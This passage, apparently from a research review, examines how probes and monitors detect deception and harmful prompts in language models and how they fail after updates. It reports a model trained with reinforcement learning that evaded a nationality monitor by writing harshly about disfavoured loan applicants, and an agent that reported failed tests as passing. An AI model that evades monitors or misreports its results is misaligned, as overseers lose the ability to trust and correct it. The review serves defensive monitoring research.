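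Testing a probe on new topics does not show that it detects lying if the prompts keep the same format. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history in a small Qwen model. However, all the lies came from the same kind of prompt, and the paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognise the prompt template. A stricter test would keep the topic the same and change what leads the model to lie.

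False alarms can also show that a probe has learned the wrong concept. According to Natarajan and colleagues, follow-up studies found that deception probes often flag harmless fiction and role-play. One of those studies concluded that such probes distinguish recalling facts from other tasks, such as writing science fiction. The high-stakes probe flagged a message about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors, but stopped when McKenzie and colleagues deleted the word "emergency". Anyone building a monitor should therefore test it on harmless texts that share the words, format or role of the texts it is meant to catch, since a random sample of ordinary traffic contains too few of these to reveal such faults.

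### Whether "deception" has a stable label

Smith and colleagues' doubts about lies told on request are part of a larger objection that nobody yet has examples of strategic deception reliable enough to test a detector on. They adapt a scale of deception from research on animals. A stick insect deceives through its shape, an opossum that plays dead deceives by reflex, and a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will then believe. Only the last resembles the deception that worries AI developers most, and a detector that works on reflexive deception might miss it.

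One of their examples shows how hard it is to tell the difference. Researchers trained a model with reinforcement learning to summarise loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the decision. The training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. It might have planned to hide the real reason, or acquired a habit of writing harshly about some people. Smith and colleagues think the habit is more likely in such a narrow task, but the summaries would look the same either way, so reading them doesn't establish whether a deception detector should raise an alarm.

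There are several ways around the problem, and Smith and colleagues find all of them useful but none sufficient alone:

- One could detect lying, defined as stating what the model believes to be false, and ignore its motives. This still requires knowing what the model believes.
- One could take labels from the model's written reasoning. They think this is sound for current models but may not remain so.
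- One could train model organisms to deceive, but it is just as hard to establish what these models believe and want.

The same objection applies to Natarajan and colleagues' matched probes. Dividing deception into types such as bluffing and concealment makes the labels more specific, but a model can still produce each type by habit or on instruction.

The objection applies less to monitors for events that someone can check. For example, a log can show that a test failed when an agent reported that it passed. Labelling that report as false doesn't require knowing the agent's motives, so the label is stable and a researcher can measure the monitor's false alarm rate. Such a monitor can catch misconduct, but its success isn't evidence that it would detect a concealed plan. Monitors that read activations are also least necessary for the problems that are easiest to label well. Smith and colleagues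 observe that developers can usually measure and correct non-strategic problems such as flattery by looking at behaviour.

### Changes after deployment

Some changes to how a model is run have little effect on a probe's verdicts. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, varied the batch size and numerical precision, which slightly alters every activation, but only 0.076% of the probes' verdicts on prompts changed.

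Updating a model can greatly increase a probe's false alarm rate. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained probes for harmful prompts, set their thresholds for 1% false alarms, and then ran the same probes and thresholds on updated versions of the models. When post-training turned Mistral 7B from a base model into an assistant, the false alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, although the AUC fell by only 0.0058.

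The two results are compatible because the AUC depends only on how the scores rank. Suppose harmless scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 2.33, so that 1% of them exceed it. If an update adds 1.3 to every score, harmful or harmless, 15% of the harmless scores exceed the threshold, but the ranking stays the same. Real updates also change the spread of the scores. Shire and Kim could predict most of the changes in the false alarm rate from the new mean and standard deviation.

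The false alarm rate at least doubled in ten of 18 comparisons and at least halved in one. Eight of those ten were among the first nine comparisons, which were mostly between a base model and the assistant trained from it. The other nine mostly compared later versions, but they also used a different prompt format, so it is unclear which difference made the false alarm rate more stable.

The one large decrease is more worrying for safety, because an operator would notice many false alarms but might mistake a drop in alarms for an improvement. Between two versions of Mistral's 7B assistant, the share of harmful prompts detected fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, while the AUC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973.

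Safety training may be especially disruptive to a probe's threshold. Shire and Kim fine-tuned the Mistral base model for 100 steps on different datasets. In the layer where the threshold failed worst, the false alarm rate reached about ten times its target after training on a safety dataset and 1.4 times after training on general instructions. In layer 12, the safety training shifted harmless activations nearly at a right angle to the probe's direction (a cosine of 0.035), but the shift was so large that it still moved the probe's reading about 30 times as far as the general training did.

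The easiest repair is to keep a set of harmless prompts, score them on the new model, and reset the threshold. In the first nine comparisons, this brought the average false alarm rate to within 2% of its target without any new labels. The stored prompts must resemble current traffic. Resetting the threshold does not restore detection. In the Mistral example, the probe caught 39.6% of harmful prompts before the update and 35.1% afterwards with the new threshold. An operator should therefore also keep labelled harmful prompts, and measure both the false alarm rate and the detection rate at the threshold in use after every update.

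New tasks usually require new examples, not just a new threshold. McKenzie and colleagues improved their high-stakes probes by adding as few as 32 labelled conversations from the setting where the probes would run. With more of these conversations, the probes outperformed the best prompted text monitor, though the researchers did not fine-tune any text monitor on the same data.

Training a model against a detector can make the detector unreliable. If a monitor's scores have influenced training, the monitor needs to be checked against evidence that did not influence training.
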